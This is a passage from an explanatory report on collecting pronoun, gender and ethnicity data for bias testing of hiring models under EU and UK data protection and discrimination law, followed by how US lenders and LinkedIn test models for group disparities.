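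SNCF Connect argued that it needed titles to address customers politely as part of its contract with them. The Court replied that the company could use a neutral greeting. SNCF Connect also said that some night-train compartments are reserved for one gender. The Court replied that the company could ask only the passengers who wanted those services.

The company could still have relied on its legitimate interests, but only if it had told customers what those interests were when it collected the titles. It also had to show that the titles were strictly necessary, and that customers' rights didn't outweigh its interests. The Court doubted that titles were necessary, because a company can personalise its marketing with first and last names. It also held that a customer's right to object later can't justify collecting unnecessary data.

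In its final decision, *Association Mousse* (2025), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled CNIL's rejection of the complaint. The court explained that the GDPR doesn't in itself prevent companies from processing titles, and that SNCF Connect could have achieved its aim with an optional field.

An employer that collects pronouns for its emails should therefore make the field optional. If some people leave it blank, the data can miss a difference in how groups are treated. But testing for bias is a separate purpose, and collecting pronouns for it is easier to justify as necessary. An employer can replace "Madame" with a neutral greeting without knowing anyone's gender, but it needs some information about gender to check whether women get fewer interviews.

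The employer has to tell applicants about this purpose when they fill in the form, because they have no particular reason to expect it. The employer would also struggle to show that it needs pronouns to compare men and women if the form already has a gender field.

The Court's answer about night trains suggests that the employer should also consider asking fewer people. With complete answers from a random sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the team could estimate the 7.5-point gap in the hiring case to within about 4 points either way, which would be enough to detect the gap but not to measure it precisely.

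### What makes a gender record accurate?

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and the Court of Justice applied this rule to gender in *Deldits* in March 2025. Hungary had granted VP, an Iranian, asylum because of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum register listed VP as female. Officials refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery.

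According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), whether personal data is accurate depends on why an organisation collected it. If Hungary recorded VP's gender to identify VP, its register should apparently show the gender VP lives as, not the one assigned at birth. Officials can ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but cannot require proof of surgery.

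National courts may apply this inconsistently. EU Law Analysis (2026) criticises a Hungarian ruling that it considers in tension with *Deldits*, and rejects the idea that only the birth registry can be a lawful source of data about sex. In March 2026, the Court of Justice ruled against another country's restrictions in a case involving a Bulgarian woman, registered as male at birth, who had moved to Italy (Agence Europe, *EU country must allow citizen who has exercised right to free movement*).

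In the hiring case, the pronouns applicants enter are accurate for writing emails to them. The data can become inaccurate if the team labels everyone who entered "she/her" as "female", and anyone mislabelled could ask the company to correct the record. The team can avoid most of this problem by keeping the column heading "pronouns" and reporting results as differences between pronoun groups.

### The AI Act's exception for bias testing

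A team that wants to test for bias by ethnicity, health or sexual orientation needs an Article 9 exception. The EU's AI Act originally provided one in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The Act classifies most hiring software as high-risk, so the exception covered the software company in the invented case but not the employer, which the Act calls a deployer because it uses the system.

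The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The new article's first paragraph keeps Article 10(5)'s exception for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These added groups can use the exception if bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation gives the example of software that scores people's applications for public permits.

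The second paragraph permits bias testing without requiring it. Providers of high-risk hiring software must look for bias from 2 December 2027, but the regulation's preamble says the exception should be available earlier so that they can prepare.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a can process special category data only to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must also meet all of these conditions:

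- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
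- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

The ban on access by other parties could cause problems in hiring, where the employer deals with the applicants but a software company holds the model. An employer that collects ethnicity data under Article 4a may be unable to share the records with the software company. The employer could still run the test itself and send back selection rates, which is a good reason for Article 4a to cover deployers.

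Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the AI Act takes its definition of special category data from the GDPR. A fairness team therefore doesn't need Article 4a to compare men with women, or she/her with he/him. Following Article 4a's safeguards would still be sensible, particularly if the data includes people who entered they/them.

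Data protection authorities had reservations about the proposal for Article 4a. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, published a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Mondaq, they supported making the AI Act easier to apply but warned that this must not weaken fundamental rights. The National Law Review reports that they wanted to keep allowing special category data in bias testing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

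The final text requires strict necessity in both paragraphs and applies the same safeguards to everyone. It is harder to say that its scope is clearly limited, because "other AI systems and models" covers nearly all AI, and a company could argue that many kinds of bias are likely to harm fundamental rights.

### Real data or a substitute?

In data protection law, a method generally isn't necessary if a less intrusive one would work about as well and the company could reasonably use it. Strict necessity might therefore seem to favour substitutes, since a team that estimates ethnicity doesn't have to ask anyone about it. Papageorgiou examined this question under the old Article 10(5), which had the same strict necessity test.

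Papageorgiou finds arguments on both sides about whether estimating ethnicity is more intrusive than collecting it. Estimating involves more personal data, because the team needs surnames or addresses as well as the estimates. It also denies people control over how a company describes them. But a stolen list of surnames is harder to misuse than a stolen list of ethnicities, because the thief would still have to estimate each person's ethnicity. Papageorgiou gives this point some weight, since the rules on special category data exist largely to prevent discrimination. The advantage disappears if the company stores the estimates next to the names.

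Good-quality real data usually works better than estimates, but Papageorgiou notes that estimates may capture discrimination based on perceived race better than applicants' own answers do.

Papageorgiou also considers what a company can reasonably do. Substitutes are cheap and work on old datasets whose subjects nobody can contact. But some inferences, such as guessing sexual orientation from a photograph, may be unreasonable even if convenient. The word "strictly" could also raise the standard, either by requiring proof that bias testing would be impossible without special category data or by making it harder to dismiss alternatives as impractical.

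Papageorgiou leaves the choice between asking people and using a substitute to be made case by case. For ethnicity in hiring, Article 4a seems to favour asking applicants, because the employer is already in contact with them, they can decline to answer, and estimates can badly distort the measured gap between groups, as they did for Black voters in the North Carolina study. For old records of people who can't be reached, a substitute may be the only practical option.

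The employer can't easily avoid the test by calling surnames "other data". On the broad reading, surnames become special category data once the team uses them to estimate ethnicity, so the employer has to justify using them too. On a narrower reading, surnames might count as other data, but the employer would have to use them first only if they could detect the bias effectively.

Gender data is less sensitive than the pronouns used as a substitute for it. If a pronoun file counts as special category data, the employer must first try "other data", such as an ordinary gender field. The employer would have a better case for using pronouns to find out whether applicants who enter they/them get fewer interviews, because a field that offers only "man" and "woman" doesn't identify those applicants.

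### What the UK regulator expects

Article 4a isn't part of UK law, but the Data Protection Act 2018 has its own exception for monitoring equality, which covers data about ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation. An employer can use this data to compare how it treats different groups, but not to make decisions about a particular person. If someone asks in writing, the employer must stop using their data for this purpose within a reasonable period. The exception arguably also covers choosing a fairer model for future applicants, since that isn't a decision about anyone whose data the employer has used.

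The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a somewhat narrower view of inferences than the EU's Court of Justice. Under its guidance, an inference may count as special category data depending on how certain it is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. For example, many surnames are associated with an ethnicity or religion, but that doesn't make an ordinary customer list special category data. The list would become special category data if a company used the names to target people of a particular ethnicity. The EU rulings described above don't bind UK courts because they came after the UK had left the EU.

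This difference hardly matters for bias testing, because a team that estimates ethnicity to compare selection rates is inferring it deliberately. But the ICO put its AI guidance under review after Parliament amended data protection law in June 2025, so British employers should check the guidance for changes.

The ICO was much stricter about accuracy in the audits of AI recruitment tools it published in November 2024. Some tools had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names or applications, often without their knowledge, instead of asking them. The ICO concluded that inferred data would not be accurate enough to monitor bias, and that using it for this purpose would therefore break data protection law. This is stricter than Papageorgiou's analysis, under which substitutes may be acceptable when real data isn't available.

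Pronouns fit the ICO's approach better than names do, but recording an applicant as a woman because they listed she/her pronouns is still an inference, as it is under New York City's audit rule. A British employer that can put an optional gender question on the same form would find it hard to explain why it inferred gender instead.

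## When is selection by a substitute direct discrimination in the EU and UK?

Suppose the employer may lawfully hold its applicants' pronouns in London and Paris, and a developer feeds them to the hiring model. The model marks a woman down for entering she/her, and she sues. In both countries, her chances of winning depend heavily on whether the court treats this as direct or indirect discrimination.

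An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it can rarely defend direct discrimination. The main exceptions are genuine occupational requirements, such as hiring a woman to play a female role, and some differences in treatment by age. It is not a defence that the protected attribute helps to make accurate predictions. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

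Some scholars expect courts to accept a model's accuracy as sufficient justification for indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, objects that a model can predict who will win promotion because it has learned which people biased managers like to promote. An applicant who proves direct discrimination doesn't need to show that accuracy is an inadequate justification. She also doesn't need to prove intent, which is the main obstacle in American disparate treatment cases.

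### From pregnancy to country of birth

European courts treat a criterion as the protected attribute if the two are "inextricably linked". The leading case is *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training centre refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker, who was pregnant, because its insurer wouldn't cover the cost of her leave. The Court of Justice held that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination. The US Supreme Court had reasoned the opposite way in *Geduldig*.

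In the British case *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people who had reached state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Peter James and his wife were both 61, he had to pay and she did not. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still found direct discrimination.

British judges have since turned this into a test of "exact correspondence". Weerts and colleagues explain that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, but it doesn't have to disadvantage everyone who has it. It therefore made no difference that men over 65 swam free, because only men had to pay as a result of the different pension ages.

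The Court of Justice is less strict. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married, but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Same-sex couples couldn't marry in France at the time. Many opposite-sex couples also chose civil partnerships and didn't get these benefits, but the Court found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation because same-sex couples couldn't qualify.

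In 2021, the Court ruled that a workplace ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief wasn't direct discrimination, because anyone may hold a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. In *Bedi* (2018), the Court found no direct disability discrimination because the disputed rule also affected people who could retire early for other reasons. That is hard to reconcile with *Hay*, where it found direct discrimination even though the rule also affected people outside the protected group.

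In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and within easy reach elsewhere. It blamed tampering and illegal connections. The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. The Court didn't ask whether living in the district was inseparable from being Roma. It also held that the law protected the woman who complained, who ran a shop in the district but wasn't Roma herself.

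Two well-known claims failed. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because of his birthplace. The Court held that country of birth doesn't establish ethnic origin, since a country can have many ethnic groups. In *Lee v Ashers* (2018), a Belfast bakery refused to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the bakers objected to the slogan and would have refused it to any customer, and because people of every orientation support gay marriage.

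| Criterion | Protected attribute | Who loses out | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Sex | Only women | Yes |
| State pension age | Sex | Only men | Yes |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples can't marry | Sexual orientation | All same-sex couples and some others | Yes |
| Large signs of belief | Religion | Members of some religions and some others | Possibly |
| Living in a mostly Roma district | Ethnic origin | Everyone in the district | Yes, if ethnicity was the reason |
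| Country of birth | Ethnic origin | People of many ethnic origins | No |
| Support for gay marriage | Sexual orientation | Supporters of any orientation | No |

### Where pronouns belong on this scale

In the invented training data, a penalty for she/her falls on 960 women and 40 men. On a literal reading of the British test, this would not be direct discrimination, because 4% of the people penalised were men. A judge would probably resist that conclusion, because an employer that penalises everyone marked "female" in a gender column discriminates by sex even if a few men ticked the wrong box. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because some of the 40 may be transgender women who chose their pronouns deliberately.

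Weerts and colleagues suggest looking at why the criterion and the protected attribute coincide, because they read the cases as requiring more than a correlation for direct discrimination. On their reading, the attribute must determine whether someone meets the criterion, so that a claimant can say she would have avoided the penalty but for her sex. In a census dataset, they found that the label "wife" covered 2,328 women and 3 men, and "husband" covered 19,715 men and 1 woman. They consider both labels almost certainly inseparable from sex, because the words themselves are gendered. All 23 people from Laos in the same data were in the "Asian or Pacific Islander" group, but they doubt that a court would treat Laos as a substitute for race, because the sample is tiny and race does not determine whether someone comes from Laos.

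Selecting by "she/her" is much more like selecting by "wife" than by "Laos". Pronouns match sex less closely than "wife" does, but most people who enter "she/her" do so because they are women, and that reason may matter more than the percentage who match. In the earlier example, a career break, a certain hobby and a certain degree together identified women with odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%, slightly better than the 96% for "she/her". An applicant would still find it harder to show direct discrimination with that combination, because being a woman doesn't determine someone's hobby or degree.

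Courts may treat selection by some combinations of criteria as direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later began admitting girls. An employer that requires applicants to have attended the school and to be above a certain age could exclude all women, even though neither requirement does so alone.

The employer might instead describe its rule as a bonus for he/him. In the hiring case, 7,000 applicants wouldn't get this bonus, including many men who left the field blank. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, discusses a similar problem with a CV-screening tool, which an audit found to favour applicants named Jared and those who had played high school lacrosse. Favouring Jareds excludes most men too, so women make up only slightly more than half of the people who lose out. Parviainen still considers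 the name inextricably linked to sex because it excludes nearly all women. Lacrosse's link to sex is less clear, since some women play it and many men don't.

A rule that favours "he/him" is closer to the rule in *Hay* than one that favours the name "Jared". Unmarried opposite-sex couples in *Hay* could have qualified by marrying, and men who left the pronoun field blank could have qualified by entering "he/him". Most women couldn't truthfully do that. Calling the rule a bonus therefore wouldn't help the employer much, at least in the EU.

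No court has set the percentage of overlap between a substitute and a protected attribute that is needed for direct discrimination. According to Kelly-Lyth, it is still unclear whether 80% or 90% would be enough, or whether the overlap has to be close to 100%.

The pronouns must also significantly influence the result, though they don't have to be the main cause. Weerts and colleagues suggest changing the suspected substitute and scoring the application again. If "he/him" would have got the woman an interview, she has strong evidence. If her score stays the same, the field didn't affect it, even though the model could have discriminated through that field.

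### Can a model be biased like a recruiter?

A career break isn't inextricably linked to sex, since most women in the invented data never took one. But Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that a model can discriminate directly even through a looser substitute like this. They challenge the common view that the law on indirect discrimination should be the main legal response to biased algorithms.

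Under British law, a recruiter who unconsciously marks women down discriminates directly. As Kelly-Lyth explains, the three scholars would treat a model the same way if it learned to prefer men's traits because biased recruiters used to hire more men. On this view, the career-break penalty is direct discrimination because the model learned it from biased recruiters, and the employer could not defend it as justified.

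*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by the same three scholars, leaves this theory aside and covers only inseparable criteria. Judges have always decided cases of unconscious bias intuitively, so there is no clear test to apply to a machine.

Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that a person discriminates directly by regarding someone's protected attribute as a reason to treat them badly. This account is harder to apply to a model. A manager who orders a penalty for career breaks to keep women out clearly discriminates directly, but an employer whose model learned the penalty without anyone noticing may not.

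Parviainen draws on a broader version of their account, which requires only that the protected attribute shaped the decision-maker's reasoning. An applicant could then argue that a language model discriminates directly because it learned from text full of human prejudice. Parviainen acknowledges that this goes further than *CHEZ*, where the Court asked whether ethnic origin had determined the decision.

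The argument may also apply too broadly. Nearly all real hiring data contains traces of past discrimination, and an employer may have no practical way to remove them. If every model trained on such data discriminated directly, few employers could lawfully use one, however carefully they had tested it. Bias can also be hard to separate from fact. In Kelly-Lyth's example, slow speech and active verbs predict good sales, but only because clients prefer to buy from men and men more often talk that way. The prediction is correct, but the employer may still be choosing people by sex, and clients' prejudice is not a legal excuse.

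*Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* argues that, in European human rights law, indirect discrimination is a better tool than direct discrimination because its focus on effects catches substitutes that nobody anticipated. That is a good reason to keep using indirect discrimination law, but not to excuse an employer whose model depends on an obvious substitute such as pronouns.

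The theory is therefore most convincing when auditors can trace a penalty to biased decisions, as with the career break, and much weaker when the only evidence is that a model was trained on data from an unequal world.

Under the EU directives, an applicant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Has analysis of AI systems potentially discriminatory impact been too narrow* points out that this could be difficult for an employer that doesn't understand its own model. But an applicant who can't find out which features a large language model used can't show that one of them was inseparable from sex, so she would have to rely on how the model treated people like her.

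### Does European law have gaps?

Scholars disagree about whether the law needs new rules or better enforcement. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) finds that indirect discrimination law already covers many biased algorithms but is vague and hard to enforce. For example, a bank customer who gets an automated refusal can't see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate number of women. The paper recommends separate rules for different sectors, since sectors such as lending and policing raise different problems.

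Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius are concerned about unfair treatment that no protected attribute covers. Dutch insurers charged some drivers more because their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. This may be unfair even if it has nothing to do with sex or ethnicity, but the EU directives protect only a fixed list of attributes. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare such closed lists with open ones, which let courts recognise new kinds of unfair treatment but give companies less certainty.

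Kelly-Lyth considers existing European law "remarkably robust" and says most of its gaps predate algorithms. She would reinforce the law by requiring employers to disclose more about their systems. Parviainen suggests using the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination on any ground "such as" those it lists. Because the GDPR applies to hiring software, courts could apply the Charter, though so far they have been reluctant to. The Charter also lets employers justify direct discrimination, so it would give applicants broader but somewhat weaker protection.

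A woman whom a model scores lower for entering she/her doesn't need any of these reforms, because sex is on every list of protected attributes. She would still benefit from greater disclosure, since applicants rarely know how a model used their answers. The closed lists matter more to people who enter they/them, because the EU directives don't mention non-binary identity.

### *For Women Scotland*

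In Britain, the legal meaning of "sex" also affects what pronouns are a substitute for. Scotland passed a law in 2018 to get more women onto public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted transgender women as women if they had a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal gender. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance.

In *For Women Scotland Ltd (Appellant) v The Scottish Ministers (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "sex", "woman" and "man" in the Equality Act 2010 "mean (and were always intended to mean) biological sex", as quoted in a leaflet by For Women Scotland (2025). A gender recognition certificate therefore doesn't change someone's sex under the Act.

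The ruling changes nothing for most applicants, because the Act already treated everyone without a certificate as their biological sex. By June 2024, only 8,464 people had ever obtained a certificate, compared with an estimated 96,000 transgender people in England and Wales alone. But the ruling confirms that she/her and "woman" don't match exactly in British law. A transgender woman who enters she/her is a man under the Act's definition of sex, so an employer could cite her case to argue that its penalty doesn't fall only on women.

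The Supreme Court illustrated discrimination based on perceived sex with the example of a transgender woman whom an employer refuses to hire because it thinks she is a biological woman. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Supreme Court rules on meaning of ‘woman’ and ‘sex’ in Equality Act*, she can claim direct sex discrimination even though the employer was mistaken about her sex.

A transgender woman whose score fell because she entered she/her could argue that the employer likewise treated her as a woman. The employer might reply that a model doesn't perceive anyone. But an employer that used pronouns to stand in for sex has already assumed that she/her applicants are women. If a court accepts this, the penalty falls only on women and people the employer has classed as women, so the 40 exceptions in the training data no longer help the employer.

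Pronouns may also track gender reassignment, which the Equality Act protects separately. This protection covers anyone who is proposing to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process of reassigning their sex. One lawyer in the case pointed out that no particular physical change is required. Transgender people are protected with or without a gender recognition certificate, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules that meaning of ‘man’ and ‘woman’ in Equality Act*. If the model also receives sex at birth or a former name, it could learn to penalise applicants whose pronouns don't match, and a transgender applicant could claim direct discrimination because of gender reassignment.

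| What the model penalises | What the pronouns stand for | Most likely UK claim |
|---|---|---|
| she/her, entered by a woman | Sex | Direct sex discrimination |
| she/her, entered by a transgender woman | Perceived sex | Direct sex discrimination by perception |
| Pronouns that differ from sex at birth | Gender reassignment | Direct gender reassignment discrimination |
| they/them | Non-binary identity | Unsettled |

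In 2020, an employment tribunal ruled that the protection for gender reassignment covered a gender-fluid engineer at Jaguar Land Rover. Other tribunals don't have to follow that decision, and some people who use they/them aren't reassigning their sex. An applicant could also argue that the employer penalised her for not using the pronoun it expects of women, much as in the American *Price Waterhouse* case, but that claim would be less certain.

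The British ruling doesn't apply in France. The EU's Court of Justice has treated discrimination over gender reassignment as sex discrimination since 1996, and French law explicitly protects gender identity. A transgender applicant there would have less need to prove what the employer perceived.

### When an employer may favour women

An employer that added three points to every she/her application would directly discriminate against men, even if it meant to help women. The Eastleigh case shows that a good motive is no defence to direct discrimination. The bonus would have to fall within the rules on positive action, which permit limited measures for groups that face a disadvantage or are under-represented.

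These rules mostly allow an employer to break ties. In Britain, it may prefer a woman over a man if the two are equally qualified, women are under-represented, and the preference is a proportionate response. It can't have a policy of always preferring women. Under the Scottish boards law, an appointing body may likewise prefer a woman only if no candidate is the best and nothing about the equally qualified man's situation justifies choosing him.

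The Court of Justice has set similar limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference that left room to consider each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified woman ahead of a better qualified man.

A three-point bonus fails these tests because it moves women past men with higher scores. The employer also can't create ties by setting the standard low. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then favoured some of them because of their protected attributes. In 2019, an employment tribunal ruled that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man who had done well in the interview.

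In Britain, pronouns are the wrong data even for breaking a genuine tie. The Scottish government lost its case because it used a certificate to decide who counted as a woman for a positive action measure. An employer that used she/her pronouns to identify women would make a similar mistake, and would also overlook women who left the field blank. Employers have more freedom before selection, when they can advertise where more women will see the job or offer training to encourage women to apply.

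### The hiring case in London and Paris

The employer should keep pronouns out of the model in both Paris and London. Penalising she/her pronouns would very probably be direct sex discrimination in Paris. It is likely to be in London too, though the exact correspondence test gives the employer more room to contest this.

Comparing selection rates treats nobody less favourably, so discrimination law doesn't prohibit the bias test. Replacing the model is also easier to defend than adjusting scores. Kelly-Lyth argues that if a less biased model is equally accurate and reasonably available, an employer should adopt it, because the current model is then not necessary. The replacement, with its ratio of 0.93, meets these conditions.

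A rejected man could cite *CHEZ* and argue that the employer introduced the new model for reasons relating to sex. The employer could reply, as in the United States, that the new model applies the same rule to everyone. The employer has the better argument if it takes the same precautions as it would in the United States.

Buying the software from another company wouldn't protect the employer. Kelly-Lyth compares a hiring model to a paper form that deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school. The employer is liable regardless of what the person adding up the points was thinking, and should be equally liable if software adds them up.

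## How do companies and their lawyers draw the line?

Companies rarely publish the advice their lawyers give them about group data. The fullest evidence comes from American lenders, which have had to prevent discrimination in their scoring models for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about how lenders do this. Two of the researchers, Black and Koepke, also co-wrote the 2024 article calling for a legal duty to search for fairer models. They therefore have a stake in the debate, although this study mostly describes what lenders do.

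All the interviewees at lenders subject to credit discrimination law described a team responsible for this work. These lenders control who may use group data and at what stage, rather than banning it outright as the memo in the hiring case did.

### Green, yellow and red lists

Lenders often start by ranking their models by risk. A model that approves or prices loans gets a closer review than one whose results barely affect customers.

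Reviewers then check the model's inputs for protected attributes and obvious substitutes. They ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. A former regulator said that lenders often sort inputs into three lists. The last column below applies the same idea to the hiring case.

| List | Meaning for a lender | Likely example in hiring |
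|---|---|---|
| Green | Clear, defensible link to credit | Years of relevant experience |
| Yellow | Needs more analysis | Career break |
| Red | Not allowed in the model | Gender, pronouns |

A reviewer using these lists would probably have caught the pronoun field, which the lawyers' memo didn't cover because it named only one column. But reviewing inputs one at a time can miss combinations that identify women.

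Companies therefore also test the results of their riskiest models by group. Some lenders use the impact ratio, and others compare groups' average scores. One lawyer's bank compared the default rates a model predicted for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap between the groups was no wider than the past one. This is a weak test, because past default rates may reflect unfair loan terms. Another bank often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because its lawyer wasn't sure what the bank would change in response to the results.

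One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

### Keeping modellers away from group data

Many lenders separate the people who build a model from the people who test it for discrimination. Only the testers have access to group data, which makes it easier to show that nobody put race or sex into the model. Some lenders don't let modellers see the test results. One engineer said the testers would tell modellers to change a model without showing them the analysis, so the modellers didn't know what to change.

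*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, the earlier study of fairness practitioners, found the same arrangement in finance. One participant thought lenders wanted testing to be "a black box", partly to stop modellers from designing around the test.

The separation worked reasonably well when models were small and easy to rebuild. With larger models, the two teams can spend a long time passing versions back and forth. An engineer who wanted to consider fairness during development cited this as one reason for leaving a company. Some lenders now let the modelling team do the testing itself, but only after it has built the best-performing model.

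One lender compromises by letting its modellers submit a model to an automatic bias estimator, which reports disparities without giving them anyone's race. The lender limits how many times they can use it because its lawyer worried that someone could run 150 versions and work out the group data indirectly.

In the hiring case, suppose an estimator reports only the impact ratio, which is 0.7500. A modeller changes the model so that it selects one more applicant, then runs the estimator again. A new ratio of 0.7512 means that applicant entered she/her, and 0.7492 means he/him. The modeller has learned one person's pronouns from two runs and could do the same for other people.

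A cap limits how many people a modeller can identify this way. Rounding the ratio to two decimal places would also hide this difference, since both results round to 0.75. The cap also helps because the best ratio out of 150 attempts may be partly luck and may not hold up with new applicants.

### When a test finds a gap

Many interviewees said they would look for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most did this by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several considered the method outdated because complex models have many other inputs that carry similar information.

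A few lenders trained thousands of models and picked the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. At one company, lawyers accepted the use of group data to compare models because the team kept the data at "arm's length" from the building process. Another company used generative adversarial networks to reduce bias. Such methods typically train a model alongside a second one that predicts people's group, and adjust the first to make those predictions less accurate. Group data then influences the model's weights much more directly, so lawyers at different lenders evidently disagreed about how much the same law allowed.

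The fairness team usually can't insist on a fairer model. At several lenders, an executive could reject its advice and accept the legal risk. Modellers sometimes objected to tiny losses in performance, and one vendor recalled them arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another vendor thought such objections were inconsistent, because lenders might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

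If a lender keeps a model with a gap, it often prepares a document to justify the decision to regulators. The document describes the model and its inputs, reports the test results, lists any fairer alternatives and explains why the lender rejected them. Preparing it can make executives think about the decision, but it can also become a substitute for fixing the model. One interviewee said that many lenders mainly wanted to look as though they were searching for alternatives.

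### An accepted substitute can discourage better data

When the CFPB published its method for estimating race with BISG, lenders gained a way to test for discrimination without asking customers about race. Black and colleagues found that many lenders used it, but concluded that it had created a "perverse incentive" to avoid collecting people's own answers. Lenders may ask customers about race in limited circumstances, but outside mortgages they generally don't.

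A participant in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* described similar reasoning at a financial company. Few customers answered its optional survey. Explaining the survey's purpose more clearly might have drawn more responses, but more reliable data could also have increased the company's liability. The company used the responses it had only to check its estimates.

Pronouns could have the same effect. If regulators accepted them as a standard substitute for gender, employers would have less reason to ask about gender or to follow up with people who left the pronoun field blank.

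The lending study includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have left out legally sensitive details or made their employers sound more diligent than they were. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026. Interviewees said that regulators' inspections drove their work more than lawsuits did, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Some lenders have therefore probably cut back on testing since the rule change, although they still have other legal reasons to do it.

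### Why companies avoided group data

Caution about group data long predates the current political dispute. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020), a comparison of American credit, employment and health care, reports that in the 1990s the Federal Reserve twice considered letting lenders collect group data voluntarily for ordinary consumer loans. Lenders objected to the cost and warned that the questions might put off minority applicants. The Federal Reserve also worried that having the data would make discrimination easier, and in 2003 it kept the general ban.

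Many health insurers believed it was illegal to collect data on race and ethnicity, until a legal analysis concluded that they could do so to reduce disparities. The lawyers in the hiring case may have made a similar mistake by treating a rule about using gender data as a rule against holding it.

Technology companies had less guidance than lenders or employers, and the easiest course was to collect no data on protected attributes. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* drew on interviews with 38 people from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies. One product manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of a bias test against the risk that the results would leak or end up in a lawsuit. Practitioners also feared finding a problem that their company had no plan to fix.

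The companies in this study mostly struggled to get data on race, but nearly all of those that collected their own data had gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Companies in hiring could often use employers' records of sex and race. One of them was "deeply opposed" to inferring such information. A memo that bans an existing gender field therefore seems unusual, at least among these companies.

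Some practitioners did use substitutes as a rough signal. For example, one might compare subscription tiers when income data isn't available. They would investigate a large gap between tiers but wouldn't treat it as a measurement of the gap between rich and poor. Pronouns could serve a similar purpose when a company has no gender data.

In 2020, Bogen and colleagues couldn't say whether Airbnb or Facebook would infer race to look for bias, but both companies have since described ways of doing so. The researchers also noted that companies weren't yet widely using encryption to test for bias, which LinkedIn now does routinely. The EEOC has since decided to end annual workforce reports, which may deprive hiring practitioners of some of the data they relied on.

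### How LinkedIn estimates race

Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* that LinkedIn considered inferring it from members' group affiliations, but rejected this because affiliations can be misleading and because the company didn't want to assign a race to anyone. Instead, LinkedIn combined the survey answers with BISG probabilities.

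Two teams at LinkedIn run each test. The testing team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the results of the system being tested.

1. The testing team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. It then combines them with the BISG estimates.
2. The product team encrypts each member's result. The two teams match their records using encrypted member IDs.
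3. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the products, without being able to read the results.
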